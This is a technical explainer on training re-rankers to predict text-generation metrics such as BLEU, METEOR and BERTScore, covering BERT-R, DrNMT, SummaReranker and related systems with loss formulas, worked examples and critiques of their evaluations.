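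BERT-R starts from BERT-base, a 12-layer language model. Before training it on any scores, the team adapted it to dialogue by training it further on DSTC8, a collection of over 20,000 conversations between users and a virtual assistant. They hid 15% of the tokens and trained the model to fill them in.

### From six predictions to one choice

BERT-R reads the user's message u and a reply r together. BERT places a special token at the start of its input, and the output vector for that token, v(u, r), acts as a summary of the pair. It contains 768 numbers. Six linear layers, called heads, each turn this vector into one predicted score:

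ŷₖ(u, r) = wₖ · v(u, r) + bₖ

Here k stands for one of the six scores, wₖ is a list of 768 weights, and bₖ is a constant. Training adjusts the heads and BERT's own weights to make the predictions as close as possible to the true scores. With N training pairs, the loss is the mean squared error for each score, added up over the six:

Loss = Σₖ (1/N) Σₙ [ŷₖ(uₙ, rₙ) − yₖₙ]²

To choose among new candidates, the system adds the six predictions and returns the reply with the highest sum:

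S(u, r) = ŷ_BLEU + ŷ_METEOR + ŷ_precision + ŷ_recall + ŷ_F1 + ŷ_ConveRT

BERT-R does not really need to predict the ConveRT score, because that score depends only on the user's message and the reply, and a running system has both. According to *ConveRT* (2019), the compressed model takes up just 59 MB, so a system could calculate the similarity exactly and use BERT-R to predict only the five scores that require a reference.

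### What BERT-R can learn without the reference

The limits in this part follow from BERT-R's design. Liu and colleagues did not test for them.

BERT-R receives neither the reference nor the dialogue act, so it cannot determine what the human assistant said in this conversation. Its squared error is therefore lowest when it predicts the average score that the candidate reply would get across all the human replies that might have followed the message.

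Suppose the human assistant wrote something like "yes it has free parking" in 70% of similar conversations and something like "yes you can park there at no cost" in the other 30%. A candidate scores 0.9 if it uses the same kind of wording as the reference and 0.2 otherwise.

| Candidate's wording | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Common | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 |
| Less common | 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 |

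A perfectly trained BERT-R would pick the common wording every time, including in the 30% of conversations where the reference used the other wording. MBR decoding does much the same calculation, using sampled outputs instead of human replies. Typical wording is often a sensible choice for a booking assistant, and favouring it protects against strange outputs, but it also means that an apt but unusual reply will rarely be chosen.

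The missing dialogue act is a more practical problem. If two candidates contradict each other about whether a hotel has free wifi, BERT-R cannot tell which is correct. At best, it can learn that hotels in the training data usually have wifi. The generator does receive the dialogue act, so most candidates may well be accurate, but BERT-R cannot identify the inaccurate ones. *Reranking Overgenerated Responses for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Hu, Vulić and colleagues, 2022) cites several earlier re-rankers for this kind of chatbot that all relied on the dialogue act. Since CSC-GPT already needs the dialogue act, passing it to BERT-R would have taken little extra work.

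BERT-R also receives none of the conversation before the latest message. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for a train to Bishops Stortford, says they are leaving Cambridge on Sunday, and then adds "I need to leave after 14:45 also." Judging a reply to that last message requires the earlier messages.

### Human replies as training examples

Each turn has at most five generated replies, so human replies make up at least a sixth of the training data. The human replies score far higher than the generated ones. CSC-GPT's replies average about 0.30 on BLEU, while every human reply scores 1.

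Suppose the generated replies' BLEU scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 around their average of 0.30. With one human reply for every five generated ones, the gap between the two groups accounts for about two thirds of the variance in BLEU. BERT-R could therefore remove most of its BLEU error by learning to tell human text from generated text, without learning which generated replies are better.

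At run time, every candidate comes from the generator, so a model that had learned the shortcut would pick the candidate that looked most like human writing. That could be useful if the model had learned to recognise natural phrasing, but it could equally have learned to recognise typing errors or punctuation habits.

Results from Hu and colleagues make this a realistic worry, although their re-ranker was different. It learned to classify replies as good or bad, and it chose among 20 sampled replies to messages from an earlier version of MultiWOZ. Normally, a generated reply counted as good if it was at least as similar to the reference as the output of greedy decoding. Trained this way, the re-ranker reached 20.0 BLEU. When only the human reply counted as good, BLEU fell to 13.7, below the 15.8 they got by picking a sample at random.

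They also tried models trained to pick out the real human reply from among replies from other conversations. The best reported model was right 77.2% of the time, but the generated replies it chose scored only 17.1 BLEU, below the 18.0 of greedy decoding. BERT-R should suffer less from this problem because it also learns from graded scores for the generated replies. Training it without the human replies would have shown how much difference they make.

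### The hidden weights in the sum

Liu and colleagues chose several metrics "to avoid dominance by one single score". Adding up the raw scores can still let one metric dominate, because the metrics whose scores vary most between candidates have the most influence.

This problem is familiar to people who build league tables. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) imagine a university dean who averages scores for publications, teaching and administration, intending them to count equally. If the scores are uncorrelated, and publications have a variance of 7 while the other two each have a variance of 1, publications account for 78% of the variance in the average and teaching for about 11%.

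BERTScore is the score with little variance in BERT-R's sum. Liu and colleagues computed it with RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, and according to the software's release notes on PyUp, RoBERTa models in particular produce scores in a narrow range. The table below compares two candidates using invented but plausible predictions. The last column divides each difference by the typical spread (standard deviation) of that score, which in this example is 0.20 for BLEU and METEOR, 0.02 for each BERTScore value and 0.10 for ConveRT.

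| Score | Candidate X | Candidate Y | X minus Y | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.40 | 0.25 | +0.15 | +0.75 |
| METEOR | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.10 | +0.50 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.93 | 0.95 | −0.02 | −1.00 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.91 | 0.93 | −0.02 | −1.00 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.92 | 0.94 | −0.02 | −1.00 |
| ConveRT similarity | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum** | **4.11** | **3.92** | **+0.19** | **−1.75** |

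The choice between X and Y depends on how the scores are combined, even when the six predictions stay the same. BERT-R would choose X, because X's lead on BLEU and METEOR outweighs Y's lead on all three BERTScore values. If each score is standardised (by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation), Y wins. But this sum counts BERTScore three times, although its F1 is calculated from the other two values. If F1 is the only BERTScore value in the standardised sum, X wins again, by 0.25.

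Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, give a formula for how closely each score tracks the total. They derived it for a method that trains a generator on a sum of scores, but it holds for any sum:

correlation of score i with the total = (σᵢ² + cᵢ) / (σᵢ × σ)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of score i, σ is that of the total, and cᵢ is the sum of score i's covariances with the other scores. The squared correlation is the share of the total's variance that score i explains in a linear fit. The table below applies this to the spreads in the example, assuming that the three BERTScore values rise and fall together and that the other scores are independent.

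| How the scores are added | BLEU | METEOR | BERTScore | ConveRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, as in BERT-R | 43% | 43% | 4% | 11% |
| Raw scores, but BERTScore rescaled | 18% | 18% | 58% | 5% |
| All six standardised | 8% | 8% | 75% | 8% |
| Standardised, with F1 as the only BERTScore value | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The second row uses BERTScore's optional baseline rescaling. An example in *bert-score 0.3.13*, CERN's copy of the software's documentation, has a raw F1 of 0.959 and a rescaled F1 of 0.759, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. Rescaling therefore makes every difference about six times larger, which could turn BERTScore from the least influential metric in a sum into the most influential.

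These percentages depend on invented spreads. In practice, BLEU and METEOR tend to rise together, which would increase their influence further. But the sum contains predicted scores, which vary less than the true scores when a metric is hard to predict. BLEU depends on a reference that BERT-R never receives, so the predicted BLEU scores may stay close to the average. The ConveRT score depends only on BERT-R's input, so it should be easier to predict. BLEU and METEOR probably still dominate BERTScore, but ConveRT may matter more than the first row suggests.

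The choice of dominant metric can substantially affect how much each score improves. When Hu and colleagues used METEOR to decide which training replies counted as good, their classifier raised METEOR by 4.4 points over greedy decoding and BLEU by only 0.2. When they used BLEU instead, BLEU rose by 2.3 points and METEOR by 1.6.

An unbalanced sum of scores can fail badly when it is used to train the generator itself. Ichihara and colleagues trained a language model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using the sum of BLEURT and a readability score. Readability varied more, so it had more influence on the sum, and in one example the model produced simple English with no Japanese in it, which scored 0.99 for readability. Standardising each score before adding them avoided this. *GDPO* (2026) proposes a similar correction, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists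 it as a setting in TRL, a library for training language models.

Both methods standardise within the group of outputs for one input. That would be risky with only five candidates. If their BERTScores differed by at most 0.001, standardising would make this trivial difference count as much as a large gap in BLEU. A re-ranker could use standard deviations from the whole training set instead.

Standardising the scores does not correct for overlap between them. Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, correct for it by multiplying the intended weights by the inverse of the scores' correlation matrix. If the three BERTScore values had a correlation of 0.95 with each other and zero with the other scores, each would get a weight of 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.95), or 0.34, which is almost the same as counting BERTScore once. None of these corrections shows which metric should count most,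 and Liu and colleagues did not compare different weightings with human ratings.

### Results on the metrics

Liu and colleagues tested BERT-R on MultiWOZ 2.1 and 2.2, two corrected versions of the dataset. Variation size is the average number of different wordings a system produced for the same dialogue act. The first figure covers all dialogue acts in the test set, and the second only those that occur more than once.

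| Dataset and system | BLEU-4 | METEOR | BERTScore F1 | ConveRT similarity | Variation size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, CSC-GPT alone | 29.91 | 51.34 | 92.08 | 33.41 | 2.29 / 6.66 |
| 2.1, with BERT-R | 32.37 | 54.01 | 92.40 | 34.70 | 2.22 / 6.34 |
| 2.2, CSC-GPT alone | 29.41 | 51.10 | 92.08 | 33.81 | 2.81 / 6.82 |
| 2.2, with BERT-R | 31.68 | 53.65 | 92.39 | 35.00 | 2.81 / 6.82 |

All four target metrics rose on both datasets, so BERT-R learned something about them that carried over to new conversations. The paper calls the improvements significant but reports no statistical test. BERTScore's rise of 0.32 points looks small next to BLEU's 2.46, partly because these appear to be raw scores. Rescaled with a baseline of 0.83, the same change would be from about 53 to 55.

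The gains on MultiWOZ 2.1 are also consistent with the hidden weights. If BERTScore's precision and recall rose as much as its F1, the three values together contributed about 13% of the rise in the total, although half of the heads predict them. BLEU and METEOR contributed about 70%.

Greedy decoding, a simpler method, might have achieved some of BERT-R's gains of 2.5 BLEU points and 2.7 METEOR points. CSC-GPT's output comes from sampling, and the paper includes no comparison with greedy decoding. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, which used a different generator, greedy decoding scored 2.2 BLEU points and 4.6 METEOR points higher than a random sample. Some of BERT-R's benefit may therefore have come from avoiding poor random samples.

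It is also unclear how much better BERT-R could have done with the same five candidates, because Liu and colleagues do not report the oracle score, which comes from always picking the best candidate. Hu and colleagues found that always picking the best of 20 candidates would raise BLEU by up to 16.2 points on their development set. Their re-ranker raised it by 2.0 points on the test set.

If BERT-R favours typical wording, variety should fall. On MultiWOZ 2.1, variety fell by 3% over all dialogue acts and by 5% over the repeated ones, but on MultiWOZ 2.2 it did not change. These results support the idea only weakly. The measure is also indirect, because a system can choose the most typical reply to each message and still word the same dialogue act in several ways.

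### What the human ratings can show

For the human evaluation, Liu and colleagues randomly selected 100 dialogues and recruited three raters with a background in dialogue systems. The raters read the whole preceding conversation and did not know which system had written the reply. They rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully): that the reply fits the conversation well, and that a human could plausibly have produced it. SC-GPT, in the table below, is an earlier generator that receives the dialogue act but not the user's message.

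| System | BLEU-4 (MultiWOZ 2.1) | Fit to context | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-GPT | 28.95 | 4.00 | 4.14 |
| CSC-GPT | 29.91 | 4.25 | 4.27 |
| CSC-GPT with BERT-R | 32.37 | 4.18 | 4.26 |

Giving the generator the user's message raised BLEU by about 1 point, and both human ratings rose with it. Adding BERT-R raised BLEU by another 2.5 points, but the ratings fell slightly. Whether a higher BLEU score reflected better replies therefore seems to have depended on how the increase came about. With the user's message, the generator wrote replies that suited the conversation better and happened to be closer to the references, whereas BERT-R selected replies directly for their closeness to the references.

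The drop in ratings is too small to show that BERT-R made the replies worse. Liu and colleagues report no significance test between CSC-GPT and BERT-R. Their only test compares CSC-GPT with SC-GPT, at the lenient threshold of p < 0.1.

The study was also too small to detect a difference of this size reliably. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) simulated evaluations with three raters and 100 items, the most common design at a major conference in 2019. When ratings varied as much as they did in most of the datasets examined, this design could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.8 points on a five-point scale (0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1). Even with unusually consistent ratings, it would often miss a difference of 0.2 points. BERT-R's ratings differ from CSC-GPT's by 0.07 and 0.01. The study could easily have missed a modest improvement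 or decline.

This weakness is common. The survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a finding that only 23% of papers on text generation report statistical tests of their human evaluations. It also repeats the argument that automatic metrics may be more reliable than human ratings when there are too few ratings. That argument could justify trusting BLEU over these three raters only if BLEU were an independent measure. It isn't, because BERT-R learned to predict BLEU, so the higher BLEU score mostly confirms that the training worked.

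Liu and colleagues suggest that the ratings did not improve because automatic metrics are still biased relative to human judgement. That is plausible, given how poorly BLEU and METEOR matched people's ratings of chatbot replies in earlier work, but the experiment does not rule out other explanations. BERT-R may have predicted the metrics too inaccurately to find the best replies, or the five candidates may have been too similar for the choice to matter. The raters also judged how well each reply fitted the whole conversation, most of which BERT-R never received.

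Hu and colleagues collected more ratings, but their result was similarly unclear. Six people compared replies in 100 dialogues each, and they preferred the classifier's choice to greedy decoding 49.5% of the time. They preferred a second version's choice, made by comparing each reply with labelled training examples, 57.8% of the time. Agreement between the raters was low in both comparisons, and the researchers note that many of the replies were hard to tell apart.

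BERT-R was intended to select replies that are more similar to human sentences and fit the user's message better. Five of its six targets measure similarity to what one person wrote, which is a poor measure of how human a reply sounds. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether a nightclub called Ballare has an entrance fee. SC-GPT answered "The entrance fee is 5 pounds" and CSC-GPT answered "Yes, it is 5 pounds to get in." A person could have written either, but if one of them were the reference, BLEU would give the other a very low score.

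The naturalness ratings measure human-likeness more directly, but the raters did not score the original human replies, so it is unclear whether those would have scored higher than 4.27. Neither statement they rated was about accuracy, and a reply with the wrong price can still sound human.

A re-ranker could also learn to predict naturalness itself. In another 2021 paper, *Naturalness Evaluation of Natural Language Generation in Task-oriented Dialogues Using BERT*, the same four researchers (Liu, Maier and colleagues) fine-tuned BERT to judge how natural a chatbot's replies are, and it did so better than BLEURT. Using such a model to choose among CSC-GPT's candidates would have brought the training target closer to one of the two questions the raters answered.

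## Other ways to turn metric scores into a training target

BERT-R learns to predict the value of each metric, but a re-ranker only needs to put the candidates for one input in the right order. Other developers have therefore tried targets that are simpler or depend more on how the candidates compare. Suppose a translation model produces four candidates for a sentence, with the BLEU scores in the second column below. The other columns show five training targets derived from those scores.

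| Candidate | BLEU | Exact score | Bottom quarter or not | Share of the pool | Best or worst | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1 | 0.45 | 1 | 1st |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | +1 | 0.27 | unused | 2nd |
| C | 0.35 | 0.35 | +1 | 0.21 | unused | 3rd |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 | −1 | 0.06 | 0 | 4th |

If the sentence were harder and all four BLEU scores halved, the exact-score targets would halve too, but the other four columns would stay the same. A model that predicts exact scores therefore has to learn how hard each sentence is, which doesn't help it choose between translations of the same sentence.

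### Exact scores

BLEUR, the re-ranker that Vassertail and Levy built from a copy of the translation model, predicts exact BLEU scores. If p is a translation's true score and q is the prediction, both between 0 and 1, the loss is

loss = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

which is zero when q equals p. For every source sentence, the training data contained the human translation, one translation each from greedy decoding and beam search, and up to 200 random samples. At test time BLEUR chose among five candidates from beam search. The baseline chose among the same five by average log-probability per token.

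| Test BLEU | Average log-probability | BLEUR | BLEUR and log-probability combined | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 28.23 | 28.51 | 28.69 | 32.93 |
| English–Arabic | 14.56 | 14.71 | 14.75 | 17.71 |
| English–Russian | 17.92 | 17.91 | 18.09 | 21.25 |
| Romanian–English | 33.48 | 33.96 | 34.06 | 37.50 |

On English–German, BLEUR closed only 6% of the gap between the baseline and the oracle. Even that took dozens of sampled translations per sentence, and performance levelled off at around 64 samples. On Romanian–English, BLEUR's scores tracked true BLEU clearly better than the log-probabilities did across the whole list of candidates, but hardly any better at the top of the list, which is the only part a user sees.

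### Scores relative to the pool

Lee, Auli and Ranzato (2021), in *Discriminative Reranking for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a re-ranker called DrNMT to predict how BLEU is distributed over a pool of 50 candidates. They rescaled the BLEU scores in each pool so that the worst candidate got 0 and the best got 1, and then turned the rescaled scores m into shares that add up to 1:

target(i) = exp(mᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(mⱼ / T)

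The temperature T controls how much of the total goes to the best candidates. With T = 0.5, the setting they used, the formula gives the shares in the table of four candidates. DrNMT reads the source sentence with one candidate at a time and gives each a score. The same formula, without T, turns those scores into predicted shares, and the loss is

loss = −Σᵢ target(i) × log predicted(i)

Rescaling within each pool was worth 0.4 BLEU on the German–English validation data, compared with using raw BLEU scores in the formula.

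*Energy-Based Reranking* (2020) also uses BLEU differences within a pool, but takes two candidates at a time. The better one has to outscore the worse one by a margin proportional to their difference in BLEU:

loss = max(0, α × [BLEU(better) − BLEU(worse)] − [s(better) − s(worse)])

Here s is the re-ranker's score and α sets the size of the margin. Candidates A and B differ by 0.10 BLEU and A and D by 0.40, so the model must separate the scores of A and D by four times as much. Misordering two nearly equal candidates adds little to the loss.

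A much coarser target marks only the worst candidates. Hargreaves, Vlachos and Emerson (2021) used one in *Incremental Beam Manipulation for Natural Language Generation* to train a re-ranker for systems that turn database records, such as a restaurant's name, price and location, into sentences. They labelled the bottom quarter of each pool by BLEU as −1 and the rest as +1. The loss is the sum of the absolute differences between these labels and the re-ranker's scores, which are first shifted to average zero within each pool.

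They chose this target because their re-ranker works during beam search, to discard partial sentences that will turn out badly. At a few chosen steps, the system completes every partial sentence by greedy decoding, scores the results, and moves the partial sentences with the worst quarter of scores to the bottom of the list. It orders the sentences within each group by the generator's probabilities. Re-ranking only at the end is often too late, because good candidates may already be gone. With a beam width of three, ordinary beam search had one of the human-written references among its final candidates for only 60 of 547 inputs, and their method raised this to 100.

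On restaurant descriptions, the method raised BLEU from 64.78 to 66.71. A re-ranker applied only at the end reached 65.67, but correcting for length, with no training, reached 66.47. Two of the researchers compared the method's output with the length-corrected output without knowing which was which. They rated the two equally fluent in 76% of cases and found no significant difference in invented facts or repetition. Hargreaves and colleagues take this as a sign that BLEU is unreliable even for comparing similar systems. That may be so, but the two systems were only 0.24 BLEU apart, and people would probably not notice so small a difference even if BLEU were a good metric.

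### Two candidates at a time

A re-ranker can also learn from the order of two candidates and ignore the size of the gap. Yi, Goel and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators*, did this for an Amazon chatbot that makes small talk. For each user message they took 15 replies from beam search, formed every possible pair, and trained a small network to give the reply with the higher BLEU a higher score:

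loss = max(0, margin − [s(better) − s(worse)])

The margin is the same for every pair. BLEU rose from 5.9 to 11.6, and human ratings rose as well. Four raters scored 250 exchanges on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average rose from 2.34 to 2.42 for coherence and from 1.80 to 2.16 for engagement.

BERT-R's ratings did not improve, and the difference may come from the two re-rankers' inputs. BERT-R reads the text of a reply and can use any pattern in it that predicts the metrics. The network that Yi and colleagues trained receives only the outputs of four classifiers, which estimate whether a reply is comprehensible, on topic, interesting, and likely to keep the conversation going. These classifiers were trained on human labels for about 160,000 turns of conversation. Training on BLEU could change only how the network weighted the four estimates of human judgement, so it could do little harm. Their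 generator was also weak, producing replies such as "I found", which left more room for improvement.

Jiang, Lin and Ren (2022), in *PairReranker*, argue that scoring candidates separately makes it hard to notice small differences between them. Their model reads the input and two candidates together and gives each candidate a score. For every metric, it treats the better candidate as a positive example and the worse one as a negative example. With the standard loss for this kind of classification, that gives

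loss = −log σ(s(better)) − log[1 − σ(s(worse))]

where σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which turns a score into a probability. The training loss is the average over all the metrics. To save computation, the team trained on a single pair per input, the best candidate and the worst. When choosing an output, the model compares the current favourite with each remaining candidate in turn and keeps the winner, so a pool of 15 takes 14 comparisons.

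Other researchers found no advantage in comparing candidates directly. Lee and colleagues added a layer to DrNMT to compare all 50 candidates, and validation BLEU stayed at 27.6. Hargreaves and colleagues found in preliminary tests that comparing pairs worked about as well as scoring candidates separately at beam widths up to 10, and worse at 30. Neither experiment used the PairReranker design, in which the model reads both texts together from the first layer, so the results don't refute the argument.

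### SummaReranker: the best candidate for each metric

SummaReranker, the summarisation model by Ravaut and colleagues, predicts separately for each metric whether a candidate is the best in its pool. The researchers considered having the model pick one winner from the whole pool, but used yes-or-no labels because several candidates often had exactly the same score.

The model reads the article and one candidate summary together, using RoBERTa-large, and produces a vector x. Several small networks, called experts, each process x. Every metric has its own prediction head and its own set of weights for mixing the experts' outputs:

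predictionₖ = headₖ(Σᵢ gₖᵢ × expertᵢ(x))

Here gₖᵢ is the weight of expert i for metric k. The weights depend on x and add up to 1 for each metric. Related metrics can therefore share experts, while a metric that behaves differently can use others. With five metrics there are ten experts, and training switches off half of them at a time. After training, some experts had specialised, including one used mainly for ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words.

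For each metric, the label y is 1 if the candidate has the highest score and 0 otherwise. If p is the predicted probability of a 1, the loss is

lossₖ = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

and the total loss is the average over the metrics. To choose a summary, the system adds up each candidate's predicted probabilities and takes the highest total. This largely avoids BERT-R's problem with hidden weights, because every head produces a number between 0 and 1 whatever the scale of its metric. A head that makes more confident predictions still has more influence, and overlapping metrics still count more than once. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order, have a correlation of 0.98 and get a vote each.

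SummaReranker learned from only two of the 60 candidates in the training pool for each article. Ravaut and colleagues normalised the metric scores, added them up, and kept the candidates with the highest and lowest totals. This makes training faster and gives the model a clear contrast to learn from. But the model never trains on candidates with close scores, which it usually has to choose between when picking one summary from 30 similar ones.

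The re-ranker also has to train on candidates similar in quality to those it will see in use. A summariser tends to summarise its own training articles better than new ones, because it has already seen their reference summaries. Ravaut and colleagues therefore split the training articles into two halves, trained one copy of the summariser on each half, and had each copy summarise the half it had not seen. Jiang, Lin and Ren used the same method for PairReranker, and report "fairly bad performance" without it.

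The drawback of the split is that each copy learns from only half the data. On CNN/DailyMail, the re-ranker more than made up for this. A PEGASUS summariser trained on half the articles scored 42.50 on ROUGE-1 and reached 46.12 with SummaReranker, compared with 44.56 for a summariser trained on all of them. Hargreaves and colleagues also tried holding back training data, but gave up because their generator became much worse. BLEUR learned from the translation model's output on its own training sentences, which may be one reason for its small gains.

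### What adding metrics does

SummaReranker can train on any set of metrics. The table shows how its results change with the set, for PEGASUS on CNN/DailyMail with 30 candidates per article. BARTScore values are negative, and closer to zero is better.

| Metrics in training | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No re-ranker (diverse beam search) | 44.56 | 87.36 | −2.81 |
| ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L | 47.16 | 87.74 | −2.71 |
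| BERTScore and BARTScore | 45.00 | 87.56 | −2.55 |
| All five | 46.59 | 87.77 | −2.58 |

Every version improved every metric in the table, including metrics it was not trained on. Training on all five gave 78% of the best ROUGE-1 gain and 88% of the best BARTScore gain.

BERTScore is an exception, because training on BERTScore and BARTScore gave a lower BERTScore (87.56) than training on ROUGE alone (87.74). The same happened with BART as the summariser, where the figures were 88.28 and 88.47. Ravaut and colleagues remark that BERTScore was hard to improve but don't explain why. One possible reason is that BERTScore correlates more strongly with ROUGE-1 (0.86) than with BARTScore (0.68). Three ROUGE heads may therefore identify summaries with a high BERTScore more reliably than one BERTScore head combined with a BARTScore head. BERTScore may also be harder to predict from the article and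 the candidate alone. A version trained only on BERTScore would help to separate these explanations, but the main results do not include one.

A developer who combines BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore therefore cannot assume that adding a metric to the training targets will improve the score on that metric. The result depends on which other metrics are in the sum and how well the model can predict each one.

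The gains also varied between datasets. On Reddit posts, SummaReranker raised PEGASUS's ROUGE-1 from 26.28 to 29.83. On XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, its best result was 48.12, up from 47.33. When the XSum pool also included candidates from diverse beam search, the average of the three ROUGE scores fell slightly below that of PEGASUS alone, even though the re-ranker was trained on those scores.

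In the human evaluation, three graduate students compared 50 summaries from each of the three datasets. They saw the article, PEGASUS's top beam search summary and SummaReranker's choice, and picked the summary they thought was more faithful to the article, or declared a tie. On average, they picked SummaReranker's choice more often. This is encouraging because none of the training metrics compares a summary with the article. But the study was small, and the raters judged only faithfulness, so they might have preferred the other summary for its readability or its choice of facts.

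### How much of the gain comes from the target

DrNMT gained far more BLEU than BLEUR did, rising from 27.7 to 31.5 on German–English test data. But it also had advantages unrelated to its training target. It started from XLM-R, a language model pre-trained on web text in 100 languages, and it learned from back-translated data, which are extra sentence pairs made by having a model translate ordinary target-language text into the source language. The translation model that produced DrNMT's candidates used neither XLM-R nor back-translated data.

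Vassertail and Levy suspect that extras like these explain much of the success of earlier BLEU-trained re-rankers, though they did not test this. Lee and colleagues removed one part of DrNMT at a time, and their results support the suspicion. The figures below are for German–English validation data.

| System | BLEU | Gain over beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search alone | 24.7 | – |
| Full DrNMT | 27.6 | 2.9 |
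| Without the source sentence | 27.4 | 2.7 |
| Without pre-training | 26.8 | 2.1 |
| Without back-translated data | 25.6 | 0.9 |

Back-translated data accounts for about two thirds of the gain. It helped the translation model even more. When Lee and colleagues trained that model on the data, its score with beam search alone rose from 24.7 to 31.6, and DrNMT then added only 1.5 points.

Removing the source sentence from DrNMT's input had surprisingly little effect, reducing its gain from 2.9 points to 2.7. Most of what the model learned must therefore have been about what good English translations look like. A model without the source sentence can reject clumsy translations, but it can't detect a fluent one with the wrong meaning.

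A comparison with noisy-channel decoding, an older re-ranking method, gives another estimate of how much the BLEU target contributes. Noisy-channel decoding combines the probability of the translation given the source, the probability of the source given the translation, and the probability of the translation as ordinary text. Developers don't train the models that estimate these probabilities to predict a metric; they only tune the weights that combine them.

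| Test BLEU | German–English | English–German | English–Tamil | Russian–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 27.7 | 26.6 | 6.0 | 34.3 |
| Noisy-channel decoding | 30.9 | 29.1 | 6.3 | 36.8 |
| DrNMT | 31.5 | 29.0 | 6.4 | 37.1 |
| Both combined | 31.8 | 29.7 | 6.5 | 37.3 |
| Oracle | 37.4 | 35.9 | 9.5 | 47.0 |

DrNMT scores between 0.1 BLEU below and 0.6 BLEU above noisy-channel decoding. But it needs only one extra model instead of two, so it takes roughly half the computation.

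The human ratings are consistent with this. Lee and colleagues collected three ratings for each of 750 German–English sentences and counted differences of less than 5 points out of 100 as ties. The combined system beat beam search on 149 sentences and lost on 82, a margin that chance is very unlikely to produce. Against noisy-channel decoding alone, it won on 123 and lost on 108, a margin that chance could easily produce. Re-ranking clearly improved the translations, but much of the improvement raters noticed may have come from noisy-channel decoding, which was not trained on BLEU.

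The target may still be useful. Without back-translated data, DrNMT still gained 0.9 BLEU, and training it on a different metric changed its choices in the expected direction. When the target was TER, which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, TER improved from 54.1 to 53.5 and BLEU fell from 31.5 to 30.7. It is unclear whether relative targets work better than exact scores, because BLEUR and DrNMT differ in data, size and pre-training as well as in their targets. Answering that would require training the same model on the same candidates with each loss.

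### From tuned weights to language-model judges

Tuning translation systems on metrics is older than neural translation. The statistical systems of the early 2000s scored a translation with a weighted sum of features, such as its probability under a language model. In 2003, Franz Josef Och introduced minimum error rate training, which searches for the weights whose top-ranked translations score best on a chosen metric, usually BLEU. A year later, Libin Shen and colleagues trained linear re-rankers on lists of candidate translations, using hand-designed features. In 2012, Kevin Duh and colleagues extended tuning to several metrics at once. Their method favours Pareto-optimal translations, for which no other candidate is at least as good on every metric and better on one. This avoids adding the metrics up, which would require deciding in advance how much each should count.

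Some recent re-rankers still learn from similarity to a reference. In *A Decoding Algorithm for Length-Control Summarization Based on Directed Acyclic Transformers*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) generate headlines of a fixed length and train a re-ranker to pick whichever of 20 candidates shares the most words with the reference. Unlike SummaReranker, it processes all the candidates together and selects only one. On news headlines, it raised the sum of three ROUGE scores by 0.49 to 1.32 points, from about 86 in the shortest setting.

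Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *HLTCOE Evaluation Team at TREC 2025*, used BERTScore to train a system that answers questions about videos. They ordered the candidate answers by BERTScore and trained a model to write out the whole ranking, one answer at a time. At each step the model chooses among the answers it has not yet placed:

loss = −Σₖ wₖ log P(answer k | answers not yet placed), divided by the sum of the weights

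The full loss also includes the ordinary text between the answers. The weights are 3, 1.5 and 1.2 for the top three places and 1 for the rest, so mistakes near the top count most. On 30 development questions, the highest METEOR score rose from 0.183 to 0.250. On the official test questions, it rose only from 0.159 to 0.161, and the highest BERTScore rose only from 0.896 to 0.897. The paper concludes that its loss substantially improves the ranking, but the test results give little support for that.

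BERTScore's narrow range can also make nDCG, the team's measure of ranking quality, misleading. A perfect order scores 1, but when every answer has a BERTScore near 0.9, almost any order scores close to 1. The generator's answers scored 0.995 on the test questions before any re-ranking.

These metrics are even less suitable for open-ended questions. *SQUARE* (2026) compares several ways of choosing among eight responses to general instructions, and reports BLEU and ROUGE alongside other measures of quality. The BLEU scores are around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the chosen responses share very few phrases with the references.

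Chatbot developers have largely moved to human preferences. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT, used a reward model trained on people's rankings of responses. Its loss for each pair, −log σ[s(preferred) − s(other)], closely resembles that of the pairwise re-rankers, but a person decides which response is better instead of BLEU.

In *LLM-Blender*, Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) introduced a successor to PairReranker that chooses among the responses of 11 language models. They still used BERTScore, BLEURT and BARTScore to decide which response in each training pair was better, but they had ChatGPT judge the test responses by comparing all 55 pairs for each instruction. The responses the re-ranker chose beat those of any single model on both the metrics and ChatGPT's ranking.

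That agreement is less independent than it looks, because ChatGPT was the judge and had also written about 72% of the dataset's 110,000 reference answers. GPT-4 wrote 21%, and people wrote 7%. A re-ranker that learned to prefer responses similar to these references therefore mostly learned to prefer responses that sound like ChatGPT.

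## What happens when the best of many candidates is chosen by an imperfect score

A candidate can get the top score in its pool because it is good or because the metric overrates it. Picking the highest score favours both kinds of candidate, and a larger pool gives each more chances to appear. How much quality improves depends on how closely scores match quality within a pool, how many candidates there are, and how large the metric's worst errors are.

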